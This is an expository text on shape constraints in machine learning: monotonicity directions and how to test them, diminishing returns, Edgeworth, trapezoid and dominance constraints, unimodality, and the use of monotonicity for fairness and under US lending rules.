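The easiest way to choose a direction is to fit a linear model and read the sign of each coefficient, as Sill and Abu-Mostafa did with their bank data. Magdon-Ismail and Sill (2008), in *A Linear Fit Gets the Correct Monotonicity Directions*, proved that if a function is monotone in every input, the signs are correct when the inputs are independent or jointly normal, even if correlated. With other kinds of dependence, the signs can be wrong.

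Zhang, Li and Meng (2008), in *On Stein's lemma, dependent covariates and functional monotonicity in multi-dimensional modeling*, give an example. Let $x[1]$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let $x[2] = x[1]^2$, and let the outcome be

$$e^{-x[1]} - 0.1\,x[2]^3,$$

which falls as either input rises. The best linear fit has coefficients of about −1.10 for $x[1]$ and +0.47 for $x[2]$, so the second sign is wrong. The reason is that $e^{-x[1]}$ is a curve, roughly $1 - x[1] + x[1]^2/2$. A linear model can't bend, but it can imitate the bend by adding about half of $x[2]$. More data would only make the estimate of +0.47 more precise.

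Flexible models can make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues fitted additive curves to simulated data in which the outcome rose with one input and fell with the other. When the inputs were independent or jointly normal, at least 96% of the fits had both directions right. When the inputs formed two separate clusters, only 25.5% did with 200 examples, and 26.75% with 400. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the dependence between the inputs, but the clustered data also had much more noise (a standard deviation of 22, compared with 1.5 or less), which may explain some of them.

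They also analysed the salaries of 208 bank employees. When the model included years of experience at the bank and elsewhere, salary appeared to fall with age. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an error caused by the close correlation between age and years at the bank. But if two people have equal experience, the older one started later, and it isn't obvious that this person should earn more. An expert who says that pay rises with age probably means the overall trend, whereas the constraint holds experience fixed.

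Expert knowledge may also come from circumstances different from those in which the model is used. Abbas and colleagues took their monotonic directions from established risk guidelines, but the risk tables most clinicians use are based on patients treated before today's maintenance therapy became standard. Abbas and colleagues cite later evidence that, under this therapy, stage and grade predict progression and death, while the number of tumours and earlier recurrences predict whether the cancer returns. The guideline direction for stage may therefore matter less for recurrence than it once did.

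Errors can also come from the way the data are coded. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, which meant the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. No recorded rates fell between 40 and 120. Risk was low at 0 and high for very slow and very fast rates, so a model whose predicted risk could never fall as heart rate rose could fit the records quite well. But if a nurse later entered a healthy rate of 70, the model would have to predict at least as high a risk as for a rate of 30. Koklev checked that the numerical order of each input matched its economic meaning before constraining it, and left inputs unconstrained when the evidence was mixed.

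### Testing a direction

One way to test a constraint's direction is to compare the constrained model with an unconstrained one and with one constrained in the opposite direction. The model with the wrong direction should fit worse. Koklev's reversed constraints lowered AUC by 9.7% on the Lending Club data. On German Credit, with only 700 training examples, the drop wasn't statistically detectable. The comparison is also uninformative when other inputs can replace the constrained one, since a wrong constraint can't reduce the fit more than removing the input would.

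Even with plenty of data, average accuracy can hide serious errors in a small group. Suppose one patient in 20 has low blood pressure and a 20% risk of death, and the rest have normal pressure and a 10% risk. A model whose predicted risk can only increase with blood pressure predicts 10.5% for everyone. Its expected Brier score is only about half a percent worse, 0.0940 instead of 0.0935, but it predicts about half the true risk for patients with low pressure. And if the records reflect past decisions, as they did for asthma, the wrong model fits the data better.

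It also helps to look at where the constraints *bind*, meaning where they change the fit. In a lattice, a binding constraint often leaves neighbouring vertices with exactly equal values, like the three values of 2/3 in the exclusive-or example. An unconstrained model helps to explain these ties, as it does the flat stretches of a calibrator. If its values clearly violate the constraint and many examples support them, the prior and the data conflict. But there may be no sign of a conflict if the model has captured the forbidden effect through a correlated input, as in the inhaler example.

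A third test looks for sign changes within subgroups. Abbas and colleagues moved one input at a time to the next worse value for each patient and checked whether the unconstrained model's predicted risk fell. It fell in 90.2% of cases when the input was carcinoma in situ and in 74.3% when it was stage. They report that standard checks missed this, including plots of SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs. Plots that rank inputs by importance do miss it, because they show only the size of an effect. But the signed SHAP values revealed the problem, as 94.7% of those for stage were in the wrong direction. A table of recurrence by stage would also have been reason enough to check.

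A developer can look for sign reversals by repeating the test separately for men and women, for each age group or for each hospital. If an input has no real effect, though, about half of the subgroups will show the wrong sign by chance. A wrong sign in the model doesn't prove that the prior is wrong either. In the bladder cancer data, recurrence rose with the number of tumours, as doctors expected, but the model still moved the wrong way in 19.7% of cases. The test can only find reversals between groups that can be identified in the data.

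More data can show whether a contradiction is due to chance. In the full bladder cancer trial, the recurrence rate at higher stages was 0.59 times the rate at lower ones (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.77), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But more records of the same kind can't show whether the pattern comes from the disease or from its treatment. To find out, researchers need to know how doctors decided on treatment, or they need data on patients whose treatment didn't depend on the input in question. For the asthma rule, those could be patients at hospitals that didn't send asthmatics straight to intensive care.

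## Which other kinds of expert knowledge can be built in?

Experts often know more about a relationship than just its direction. A car dealer knows that the first 50,000 km reduce a car's value more than the next 50,000 km. A restaurant critic trusts an average rating more when it comes from 300 reviews than from three. A lattice stores the function's values at its vertices, so many statements like these become linear inequalities between neighbouring vertex values, and projection can enforce them just as it enforces monotonicity.

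For two inputs $a$ and $b$ with two grid points each, $\theta_{10}$ is the vertex value with $a$ at its upper end and $b$ at its lower end, and $\theta_{00}$, $\theta_{01}$ and $\theta_{11}$ follow the same pattern. In the car lattice, with $a$ as the safety rating and $b$ as the reversed distance, $\theta_{00} = 0.1$, $\theta_{10} = 0.4$, $\theta_{01} = 0.5$ and $\theta_{11} = 0.9$.

### Diminishing returns

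A function has diminishing returns in an input if it always moves in the same direction but each further step changes it by less. Gupta, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*, give the example of a renter, who should care more about having 60 square metres instead of 50 than about having 100 instead of 90. In a table with three evenly spaced values, the rule is

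$$\theta_1 - \theta_0 \;\ge\; \theta_2 - \theta_1 \;\ge\; 0.$$

Scores of 4, 7 and 8 for apartments of 50, 75 and 100 square metres satisfy the constraint, because the score rises by 3 and then by 1. The first inequality alone makes the function *concave*, and reversing it makes the function *convex*. If the grid points are unevenly spaced, each difference must be divided by the width of its gap.

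The same inequalities apply to the knots of a calibrator. The earlier calibrator for distance falls by 0.55 over the first 50,000 km and then by 0.15 per 50,000 km, so it is decreasing and convex. In an increasing multilinear lattice with two grid points per input, the price is a straight-line function of calibrated distance, so every car's price is also convex in distance. Simplex interpolation adds its own bend, so it needs extra constraints on the vertex values.

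The rule applies to one input at a time. If both inputs of the car lattice rise together from 0 to $t$, the price is $0.1 + 0.7t + 0.1t^2$, which rises at an increasing rate even though the lattice is linear in each input separately. Gupta, Bahri and colleagues also built neural networks that obey a stricter version of the rule, which applies to the inputs jointly, but these networks can't combine a convex input with a concave one or make an input monotone without also making it convex or concave.

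The effects on accuracy were mostly small. In a model of car sales trained on 109 examples, requiring the curve for price to be convex as well as decreasing lowered the mean squared error from 10,727 to 10,593. In a task that matched search results to queries, requiring concavity in the most important input lowered an additive model's error from 0.710 to 0.702 with a tenth of the training data, but raised it from 0.701 to 0.722 with all of it. The researchers chose the concavity constraint after looking at an unconstrained model's curve, so it wasn't strictly prior knowledge.

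### How far to trust another input

A link's past click rate is weak evidence after ten views and strong evidence after 10,000. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Shape Constraints for Set Functions*, propose two constraints for such pairs. Let $a$ be the past click rate and $b$ the number of views. The *Edgeworth* constraint, named after the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, requires the effect of the click rate to grow with the number of views:

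$$\theta_{11} - \theta_{01} \;\ge\; \theta_{10} - \theta_{00}.$$

The *trapezoid* constraint requires the range of predictions to widen at both ends:

$$\theta_{11} \ge \theta_{10} \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_{01} \le \theta_{00}.$$

These predicted click rates satisfy both:

| | Few views | Many views |
|---|---|---|
| Low past click rate | 2% | 1% |
| High past click rate | 4% | 8% |

More views lower the prediction for the link with the low past click rate and raise it for the other, so the effect of the past click rate grows from two percentage points to seven. Adding the two trapezoid inequalities gives the Edgeworth inequality, so the trapezoid constraint is stricter. The car lattice satisfies only the Edgeworth constraint. Five stars add more to the price of a car at 0 km than at 200,000 km, but the trapezoid constraint would also require a car with no stars to be worth no more at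 0 km than at 200,000 km.

Cotter and colleagues tested the trapezoid in models that take a set of any size, such as all the reviews of a product. One deep lattice network scores each review, the model averages the scores, and another network turns the average into a prediction. In one task, the models predicted sales of wooden jigsaw puzzles from customer reviews and had to trust a star rating more if the review was longer. The training data covered 155 puzzles, and the test data covered 199 puzzles a year later. *Deep sets* are the same design built from ordinary neural networks:

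| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on averaged reviews | 3,308 | 8,221 |
| Deep sets | 562 | 8,323 |
| Monotone lattice networks | 3,146 | 8,330 |
| Monotone lattice networks with trapezoid | 3,084 | 7,587 |

The trapezoid constraint lowered the test error by 9%. Gupta, Bahri and colleagues had earlier used what seem to be the same data, since each of their three sets has exactly one more puzzle. Their diminishing-returns constraints lowered the error of a lattice ensemble from 8,838 to 8,315, but an unconstrained neural network reached 5,652. That result may have been luck, because there were so few puzzles and each model had only one final training run. Still, the puzzle data don't show that constrained models predict better than flexible ones when conditions change.

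The trapezoid made little difference on the other three tasks. One was to predict from a title whether a campaign on the funding site Kickstarter would succeed. The model looked up the past success rate of each phrase in the title. For example, 73% of the 871 campaigns with "a short film" in the title succeeded, compared with 10% of the 773 with "app". It then combined these rates, giving more weight to longer and more common phrases. Accuracy was 65.8% with and without the trapezoid. In another task, guessing a recipe's cuisine from its ingredients, the trapezoid lowered the score for the top three guesses from 88.8% to 88.0%.

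### Complements and diminishers

*Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020) places the trust constraints in a larger family. Two inputs are *complements* if each has a more positive effect when the other is higher, as with the number of books in a library and the local literacy rate. The Edgeworth inequality also expresses this, because it can be rearranged as $\theta_{11} - \theta_{10} \ge \theta_{01} - \theta_{00}$, which swaps the roles of the two inputs. Neither input needs to have a positive effect on its own. Mosquitoes make a holiday worse and bug spray takes up suitcase space, but the spray is more useful when there are mosquitoes.

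One input *diminishes* another if it makes the other matter less. Reversing the Edgeworth inequality gives

$$\theta_{11} - \theta_{01} \;\le\; \theta_{10} - \theta_{00}.$$

Suppose people with neither Netflix nor HBO watch 20 minutes of video a day, those with only Netflix watch 80, those with only HBO watch 70, and those with both watch 100. Netflix adds 60 minutes for someone without HBO but only 30 for someone who has it.

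A third kind of complement rule, *joint monotonicity*, requires the output to rise when both inputs rise by the same amount, although it may fall when only one does:

$$\theta_{00} \;\le\; \frac{\theta_{10} + \theta_{01}}{2} \;\le\; \theta_{11}.$$

Gupta, Louidor and colleagues give the example of a hotel with $a$ beds, $b$ guests and a profit of $5ab - 2a + 9b$. At the four corners, the profit is 0 with no beds or guests, −2 with one bed, 9 with one guest and 12 with one of each. An empty bed loses money, but adding a bed and a guest together always raises the profit, because the average of −2 and 9 is 3.5, which lies between 0 and 12.

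### Which input matters more

Someone forecasting next week's sales may expect last week's sales to matter more than those of two months ago. *Monotonic dominance* of $a$ over $b$ requires the output to rise with both inputs, and a step in $a$ to change it at least as much as an equal step in $b$ from the same point. Besides the usual ordering of the vertex values, this requires

$$\theta_{01} \;\le\; \frac{\theta_{00} + \theta_{11}}{2} \;\le\; \theta_{10}.$$

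If $a$ is now the reversed distance and $b$ the safety rating, these three numbers are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so distance only just dominates the rating in the car lattice. This comparison depends on the units, because it treats 200,000 km and five stars as equal steps. *Range dominance* instead compares the effect of moving each input across its whole range. On a lattice with two grid points per input, it leads to the same inequalities but puts fewer restrictions on the calibrators.

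*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) defines a weaker rule for credit histories. If a borrower has equal numbers of recent and old missed payments, adding recent ones must raise the predicted risk at least as much as adding the same number of old ones. On the smallest table, where $a$ is the number of recent missed payments, the rule is $\theta_{10} \ge \theta_{01}$.

The equal starting point matters because the comparison can otherwise be unclear. Chen and Ye argue that nobody can say whether five recent credit inquiries are worse than two recent and three old ones. The fifth recent inquiry may add little risk, while inquiries spread over a longer period may also be a warning sign. Their later paper, *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (2023), calls this rule *weak pairwise monotonicity*. The *strong* version has no condition on the starting point and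 is the same as monotonic dominance. It suits differences in severity, such as a payment that is 60–89 days late compared with one that is 30–59 days late.

An additive model can satisfy the weak version and still fail the strong one. In Chen and Ye's weakly constrained network, one payment 30–59 days late added 0.8 to the risk score, one payment 60–89 days late added 1.4, and two such payments added 1.7. One delay of each kind therefore added 2.2, more than the 1.7 for two longer delays. A borrower with one of each could have lowered the score by leaving the less overdue payment unpaid for another month.

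The problem arises because the strong rule compares every slope of one curve with every slope of the other. If the curve for long delays becomes flat anywhere, the curve for short delays can't rise anywhere. Chen and Ye therefore fed the delay counts into one small network that lets the counts interact. Both borrowers then scored 2.3, and the AUC rose from 80.0% to 80.2%.

On the COMPAS data, the weakly constrained network gave a higher risk to someone with one felony and one misdemeanour (0.50) than to someone with two felonies (0.37). The strong constraint changed these scores to 0.53 and 0.54 respectively and left the AUC almost unchanged. But Chen and Ye enforce their rules through penalties at a grid of points and say they can't yet certify the result. A lattice with the dominance inequalities would enforce the constraint exactly, without penalties.

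### A single peak

Some outcomes are best at a middle value. With three grid points, a function with a single peak, called *unimodal*, satisfies

$$\theta_0 \le \theta_1 \ge \theta_2.$$

The constraint fixes the peak at the middle grid point, but an increasing calibrator in front can map any raw value to that point. Training therefore finds where the peak is, and the expert only has to know that there is one.

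With several inputs, unimodality means that the output never rises along any straight line away from the peak. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues ensured this by requiring the values to fall along every edge of the grid that leads away from the centre. Zhao, Louidor and colleagues (2022), in *Global Optimization Networks*, proved that this is stricter than necessary. On a 3 × 3 lattice, each of the centre's four direct neighbours must be no higher than the centre, but a corner only has to be no higher than the *average* of its two neighbours. Suppose the centre is 10, the point to its right is 4, the point above it is 8, and the corner between them is 6. These values break the older rule because 6 is more than 4, but they satisfy the newer one because the average of 4 and 8 is 6. The function still never rises along a straight line from the centre.

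Gupta, Louidor and colleagues tested unimodality on 464 days of data on attempts to climb Mount Rainier. Requiring the predicted success rate to have a single peak in month and in humidity lowered the test error of a calibrated lattice from 0.030 to 0.027, each with a margin of error of almost 0.002. They had suspected these peaks after looking at the data. They also counted days when nobody climbed, most of them in winter, as having a success rate of zero, which probably explains part of the summer peak.

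A single peak also helps find the best option, because inverting the calibrators shows where the peak is. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 36 jigsaw puzzles released in 2017, then used them to pick the best seller among 27 released in 2019. The unimodal model picked the best seller, although the neural network's choice sold only 5% less. When any number of pieces was allowed, the unimodal model recommended 230 and the neural network recommended zero.

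One pick per model is weak evidence. In a larger test, each model had to find good settings for an image classifier from 25 examples. Over 50 repetitions on the CIFAR-10 image data set, the classifiers averaged 70.9% accuracy with the unimodal model's settings and 67.8% with the neural network's. On four other data sets, the unimodal model was best or statistically tied for best.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

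A correct rule should help most where the training data give little guidance. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues tested this by predicting how often people had installed apps from Google's Play Store. In one experiment, they trained on the "Family" category, which contained 18% of the apps, and tested on all the others. In a second experiment, they split the apps at random and added the category as an input. The table gives the mean squared errors on the test data with 95% margins:

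| Constraints | New categories | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.279 ± 0.003 | 1.234 ± 0.011 |
| Monotonicity | 1.276 ± 0.003 | 1.236 ± 0.012 |
| Monotonicity and Edgeworth | 1.279 ± 0.003 | 1.229 ± 0.009 |
| Monotonicity and range dominance | 1.250 ± 0.002 | 1.237 ± 0.010 |
| All | 1.252 ± 0.002 | 1.246 ± 0.009 |

Dominance rules lowered the error by about 2% on new categories and made no clear difference on the random split. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tried several rules and reported the best ones, which were that the number of reviews dominates price and that price dominates the average rating. The margins of error for the new categories also reflect only the variation between repeated training runs on the same split.

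A larger test used 300,000 American search queries for training and 350,000 from other countries for testing. A monotone ensemble had an error of 0.752. Adding four dominance rules and 14 complement or diminisher rules in Edgeworth form lowered it only to 0.750. Using trapezoid constraints instead of Edgeworth constraints raised the error to 0.766.

Dominance also reduced overfitting when the training and test data were similar. To forecast weekly sales of 811 products, the researchers used a lattice with two to ten weeks of past sales as inputs. Without constraints, adding more weeks lowered the training error but raised the test error. Monotonicity reduced this overfitting, and adding dominance, which required recent weeks to matter more, reduced it further.

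### Which rules survive stacking

The inequalities describe the output of one lattice, but a deep lattice network transforms that output again. If $f$ is the lattice and an increasing function $g$ follows it, the interaction between $a$ and $b$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial^2 g(f)}{\partial a\,\partial b} = g'(f)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial b} + g''(f)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}.$$

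The Edgeworth constraint makes the first term nonnegative, but the second is negative if $g$ is concave and $f$ rises with both inputs. For example, taking the square root of every value in the car lattice changes the effect of five stars from 0.3 to 0.32 at 200,000 km and from 0.4 to 0.24 at 0 km, so the effect is no longer larger for the car with fewer kilometres. A trapezoid constraint still holds after applying any increasing function because it only restricts which of two values is higher.

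The next table gives sufficient conditions for a multilinear lattice with two grid points per input, or three for a single peak:

| Rule | Calibrators before the lattice | Function after the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Increasing | Increasing |
| Increasing with diminishing returns | Increasing and concave | Increasing and concave |
| Edgeworth | Increasing | Increasing and convex, if $f$ rises with both inputs |
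| Diminisher | Increasing | Increasing and concave, if $f$ rises with both inputs |
| Trapezoid | Increasing, over the full range | Increasing |
| Joint monotonicity | Straight lines with equal slopes | Increasing |
| Monotonic dominance | Slope for $a$ always at least the slope for $b$ | Increasing |
| Range dominance | Increasing, over the full range | Increasing straight line |
| Single peak | Increasing | Increasing |

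When a model is constrained to have a single peak across several inputs, curved calibrators preserve the peak, but the output may rise again along some straight lines away from it.

Some constraints that still hold after later layers are very restrictive about earlier ones. If two inputs and their calibrators' outputs all run from 0 to 1, both calibrators have an average slope of 1. Monotonic dominance requires one calibrator's lowest slope to be at least the other's highest, which is possible only if both are straight lines. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues found monotonic dominance and joint monotonicity hard to use for this reason. They considered Edgeworth constraints the most broadly useful in ensembles of calibrated lattices, and range dominance easy to apply.

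Trapezoid constraints also cause a difficulty in ensembles. If every lattice satisfies an Edgeworth, trapezoid or dominance constraint, so does their sum. But a lattice that contains the number of views without the click rate can satisfy a trapezoid constraint only if its output does not change with the number of views. The same lattice satisfies an Edgeworth constraint automatically, since it has no interaction between the two features. This may be another reason why trapezoids did worse in the search experiment.

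TensorFlow's *tfl.lattice_layer.LatticeConstraints* accepts all the trust, dominance and joint rules described here, along with unimodality. But *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (Narayan and Zhao, 2020) advises caution with multi-input constraints in deep models, because it can be hard to work out what they imply for the whole network.

### Rules that conflict

Projection always finds a permitted model, even when a developer combines incompatible rules, because a constant function satisfies every inequality in this section. The developer therefore gets no error message, but the model may have lost effects that the developer wanted to keep.

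Suppose a restaurant's score must never fall as the number of reviews rises, because many reviews are a sign of popularity. If the developer also adds a trapezoid constraint so that ratings count more when there are more reviews, a restaurant with the lowest rating cannot score higher with more reviews, so the number of reviews has no effect at that rating. An Edgeworth constraint would avoid this conflict. Similarly, if two inputs each dominate the other, equal steps in either must have equal effects.

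As with monotonicity, unexpected ties between vertex values may mean that a rule conflicts with the data, but here they may also mean that the rules conflict with each other.

### What inequalities can't express

An expert may know that an outcome moves in only one direction as a drug's dose rises, but not which direction. The outcome at three doses could then be 0, 0, 3 or 3, 0, 0. The average of the two is 1.5, 0, 1.5, which falls and then rises. Linear inequalities that permit two sets of values always permit their average, so they can't express this knowledge exactly. The developer can train one model for each direction and compare them, but ten such inputs would require 1,024 models. Training separate models also doesn't help if the direction differs between groups of patients whom the data don't distinguish.

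Gupta, Louidor and colleagues also excluded statements about a population, because a shape constraint must hold whatever the distribution of the data. For example, "Distance explains more of the variation in car prices than the safety rating does" may be true of one dealer's cars and false of another's, even if the same function sets both dealers' prices.

An inequality also cannot express why a pattern exists. The death rates in the pneumonia records would look the same whether asthma itself or intensive care protected the patients with asthma. Predicting outcomes under a different treatment policy requires a causal model of how hospitals choose treatments and how those treatments affect patients.

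## Can such constraints enforce fair treatment?

The constraints discussed so far state what experts believe about the world, so good data could prove them wrong. A constraint can also state how an institution ought to treat people. Suppose a company trains a model on its managers' past ratings of job applicants, and the managers marked down older people. A rule that more experience must never lower a score would conflict with those ratings, even though they accurately record what the managers did. Such a conflict would be a reason to reconsider a constraint that describes the world, but this rule is meant to keep the model from repeating the managers' unfair treatment.

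Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, express two ethical principles as ordinary monotonicity constraints on a score used to decide who gets some benefit. The first is not to penalise people for good attributes, such as higher grades, and the second is to favour the less fortunate when nothing else distinguishes two people. Philosophers call an ethics based on rules like these *deontological*. Most research on fair machine learning is instead *consequentialist*, because it compares the results for different groups. Wang and Gupta suggest many other uses, such as never fining a driver less for parking illegally for longer, or never punishing a juvenile more harshly than an adult for the same crime.

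### Violations in unconstrained models

Their first experiment predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grade average and their score on the law school entrance test. A university might use such a model to award scholarships. Among students with a test score of 15, a neural network trained on 19,064 examples gave those with a grade average of 2.7 a higher chance of passing than those with 3.5. Among students with a grade average of 2.5, it gave those with a test score of 10 a higher chance than those with 15. Boosted trees and an unconstrained additive model also penalised some students for better results.

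The second experiment uses records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. Only 122 customers in the training data were three or more months behind on their payments, and their default rates were erratic. An unconstrained additive model fit this noise and predicted a lower risk of default for customers five or six months late than for those two or three months late.

In the third, a model scores teachers' requests for classroom funding on the website DonorsChoose. An unconstrained additive model gave requests from schools at the second-highest of four poverty levels lower scores than requests from schools one level less poor, regardless of how many pupils the project would reach.

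Constraints removed all these violations. The table compares additive models with and without them on test data:

| Task | Inputs (constrained) | Measure | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 2 (2) | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit default | 2 (1) | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit default | 24 (6) | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| Classroom funding | 2 (2) | AUC | 0.517 | 0.518 |
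| Classroom funding | 28 (2) | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |

The bar exam result gives little information about how much the constraints reduce accuracy, because 94.86% of the students passed and a model that predicted a pass for everyone would do about as well. The largest loss of accuracy, on credit default with 24 inputs, amounts to about 70 more wrong predictions among the 6,000 test customers. Wang and Gupta attribute it to chance, since accuracy on the training data hardly changed. But Koklev's constrained trees also did slightly worse on what appear to be the same records, so part of the loss may be real.

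### Fair to each person, unequal between groups

A rule about individuals can hold without exception and still leave two groups with very different results. Suppose a university scores each applicant by their exam mark, adds five points if they come from a poorer school, and accepts scores of at least 70. Each kind of school has 100 applicants:

| | Mark of 80 | Mark of 60 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
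| Richer schools | 80 applicants, score 80 | 20 applicants, score 60 | 80% |
| Poorer schools | 20 applicants, score 85 | 80 applicants, score 65 | 20% |

The score rises with the mark, and at either mark an applicant from a poorer school scores higher than one from a richer school. But the university accepts four times as many applicants from the richer schools, because more of those applicants have high marks.

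*Statistical parity* requires equal average scores, or equal acceptance rates, for all groups. Wang and Gupta use a one-sided version, which only requires that the less fortunate group do at least as well on average. Monotonicity doesn't ensure even this, but they prove that it limits the violation. Let $j$ be the richer group and $k$ the poorer one, and write $f(x,j)$ for the score of someone in group $j$ whose other inputs are $x$. Let $C$ be the largest value of $P(x \mid j)/P(x \mid k)$, which compares how common each combination of these inputs is in the two groups. If the score is never negative, then

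$$E[f \mid j] = \sum_x f(x,j)\,P(x \mid j) \;\le\; \sum_x f(x,k)\,P(x \mid j) \;\le\; C \sum_x f(x,k)\,P(x \mid k) = C\,E[f \mid k].$$

The first inequality is the constraint, and the second follows from the definition of $C$. In the example, a mark of 80 is four times as common among applicants from richer schools, so $C$ is 4 and the acceptance rates are exactly at the limit. If some marks occurred only at richer schools, there would be no limit.

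Conversely, equal acceptance rates do not guarantee that each person is treated fairly. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team whose male and female applicants have the same distribution of heights. The team accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it. It accepts half of each group, but it rejects tall women and short men because of their sex.

Imposing monotonicity by projecting a model's scores onto the nearest monotone ones can't increase the advantage of the most fortunate group over the least fortunate. It can widen the gap between two other groups, though, because it may raise a middle group's scores and leave the next group's unchanged.

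*Equal opportunity* compares acceptance rates only among people who would succeed. Suppose 90% of applicants with a mark of 80 would finish their degree, and 50% of those with a mark of 60. The university then accepts 72 of the 82 future graduates from richer schools, or 88%, but only 18 of the 58 from poorer schools, or 31%. Wang and Gupta also prove a limit on this gap, but calculating it requires the inputs of the people the model accepts in each group. Anyone with that information can usually measure the gap directly.

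In the classroom funding experiment, the constraints reduced both kinds of gap between poverty levels. The figures are the largest one-sided violations, in percentage points:

| Inputs | Statistical parity, unconstrained | Statistical parity, constrained | Equal opportunity, unconstrained | Equal opportunity, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.704 | 0.017 | 0.707 | 0.037 |
| 28 | 0.751 | 0.261 | 0.397 | 0.331 |

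All the gaps were below one percentage point to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about large disparities.

### When equal rates penalise better results

Requiring equal rates without monotonicity can make a classifier treat some people worse than others with lower scores, as Cole and Williamson (2019) show in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*. They simulated a minority and a majority whose members succeed in proportion to a single test score. The majority's scores varied more, so it had more very high scores. An ordinary classifier gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. Penalizing the difference between the groups cut this to 1.13, but the classifier then treated people with scores between 0.9 and 4.0 worse than people with a score of 0.9. Adding a monotonicity constraint removed this reversal and gave an odds ratio of 1.11.

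The same thing happened with real law school data, in which women had higher grades than men but lower entrance test scores. With a strong penalty on the difference between men and women, many applicants could improve their chances by reporting a lower test score. Cole and Williamson's constrained network avoided this. On the law school data and two other data sets, it was about as accurate as the unconstrained network, or slightly less so, at the same level of group difference. Unlike Wang and Gupta, Cole and Williamson did not give the model the protected attribute, so nobody could have done better by belonging to a different group.

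### Tests in four fields

*Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* compares an ordinary neural network, an additive one and a monotone additive one in criminology, education, health care and finance. The monotone version also has rules about which of two inputs should matter more. The AUC on the test data was:

| Task | Test cases | Ordinary | Additive | Monotone additive | Violation in the additive network |
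|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 1,803 | 71.5% | 71.5% | 71.7% | Juvenile misdemeanours counted more than felonies |
| Passing the bar exam | 4,673 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% | Better first-year law grades could lower the score |
| Death after lung surgery | 117 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 66.2% | A cough counted more than coughing up blood |
| Repaying a loan (FICO) | 2,465 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.1% | Worse recent payment delays could lower the risk |

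The constraints corrected these patterns without visibly lowering AUC, but the surgery result means little because none of the three models identified any of the 16 patients who died. The study also removed race and sex from the inputs where they were present and did not report differences between groups, so it tests whether the models followed the rules, not whether the rules made outcomes more equal.

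Many such violations may come from noise. In one of the paper's simulations, the true outcome always rose with a count such as missed payments, but more and more slowly, and high counts were rare. Even with 10,000 examples, the average outcomes were out of order in 1.8% to 21.6% of repetitions, depending on how flat the true curve was. In cases like this, the fair rule is also the accurate one.

### Who chooses the direction?

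The paper goes further for one of its rules, that recent misconduct should count more than old misconduct. It argues that developers should enforce this rule even if it conflicts with the data, because forgiveness matters morally and people need a chance to improve. No data set can refute that reason, so the rule needs a moral defense.

Researchers have often chosen directions informally. Cole and Williamson set the seven directions in their German credit model "intuitively". They would rather not impose a value judgement on some attributes, such as years in the current job, yet they constrain length of employment in the credit model. They suggest asking a panel of fair-minded experts which of two people should get the better outcome. The surgery rules in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* came from its authors, who point out that they aren't doctors.

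The Adult benchmark, which predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000, is a harder case. You and colleagues required the prediction to follow the gender wage gap, so a man could never get a lower prediction than an otherwise identical woman. They give no reason beyond following an earlier paper. The direction is plausible as a description of actual earnings. According to IWPR's *Women Earn Less than Men* (2024), American women who worked full-time all year in 2022 earned 84 cents for every dollar men earned. But this figure compares averages, whereas the constraint compares people with the same education, hours and other recorded characteristics.

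Whether the constraint is acceptable depends on what the prediction is for. An economist estimating how many households earn over $50,000 needs a model that reproduces the gap between men and women. If a bank used the same model to set credit limits, it would turn a past inequality into a rule for its own decisions, because being male could never lower a customer's limit but being female could.

Dropping the constraint wouldn't solve this, because an unconstrained model can learn the gap from the data. Reversing it, so that being a woman never lowers the prediction, would probably reduce the direct effect of gender to zero. That would make the model less accurate for the economist but more defensible for the bank. Opposite constraints can therefore be reasonable for the same data set, and the developer has to decide what the score is for before choosing one.

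### What lending rules require

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) summarises it, forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. An American lender therefore couldn't use the Adult constraint, or the two-input credit model above, which used marital status as an input. The ban also generally prevents lenders from using these attributes to favour a disadvantaged group.

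The Act also entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific. Applicants can learn from a published constraint which way to change an input named in those reasons, as in the earlier example of length of employment.

The rule on age in the Act and Regulation B is close to a shape constraint, though neither mentions monotonicity. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it doesn't treat an elderly applicant's age as a negative factor. Regulation B defines elderly as 62 or over and forbids giving these applicants a less favourable value for their age than the most favoured younger group gets. In an additive model with a knot at 62, every knot from there upwards would have to be at least as high as the highest knot below 62. A curve that never falls with age would satisfy this.

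Papers on credit scoring sometimes describe monotonicity itself as an official requirement. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) refers to "regulatory and business requirements" for monotonic relationships. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* uses a strict rule that risk must never fall when any month's debt rises, but calls this a normative commitment that regulators don't demand. However, it also says that American guidance from 2011 required banks to demonstrate and document monotone relationships between risk factors and scores.

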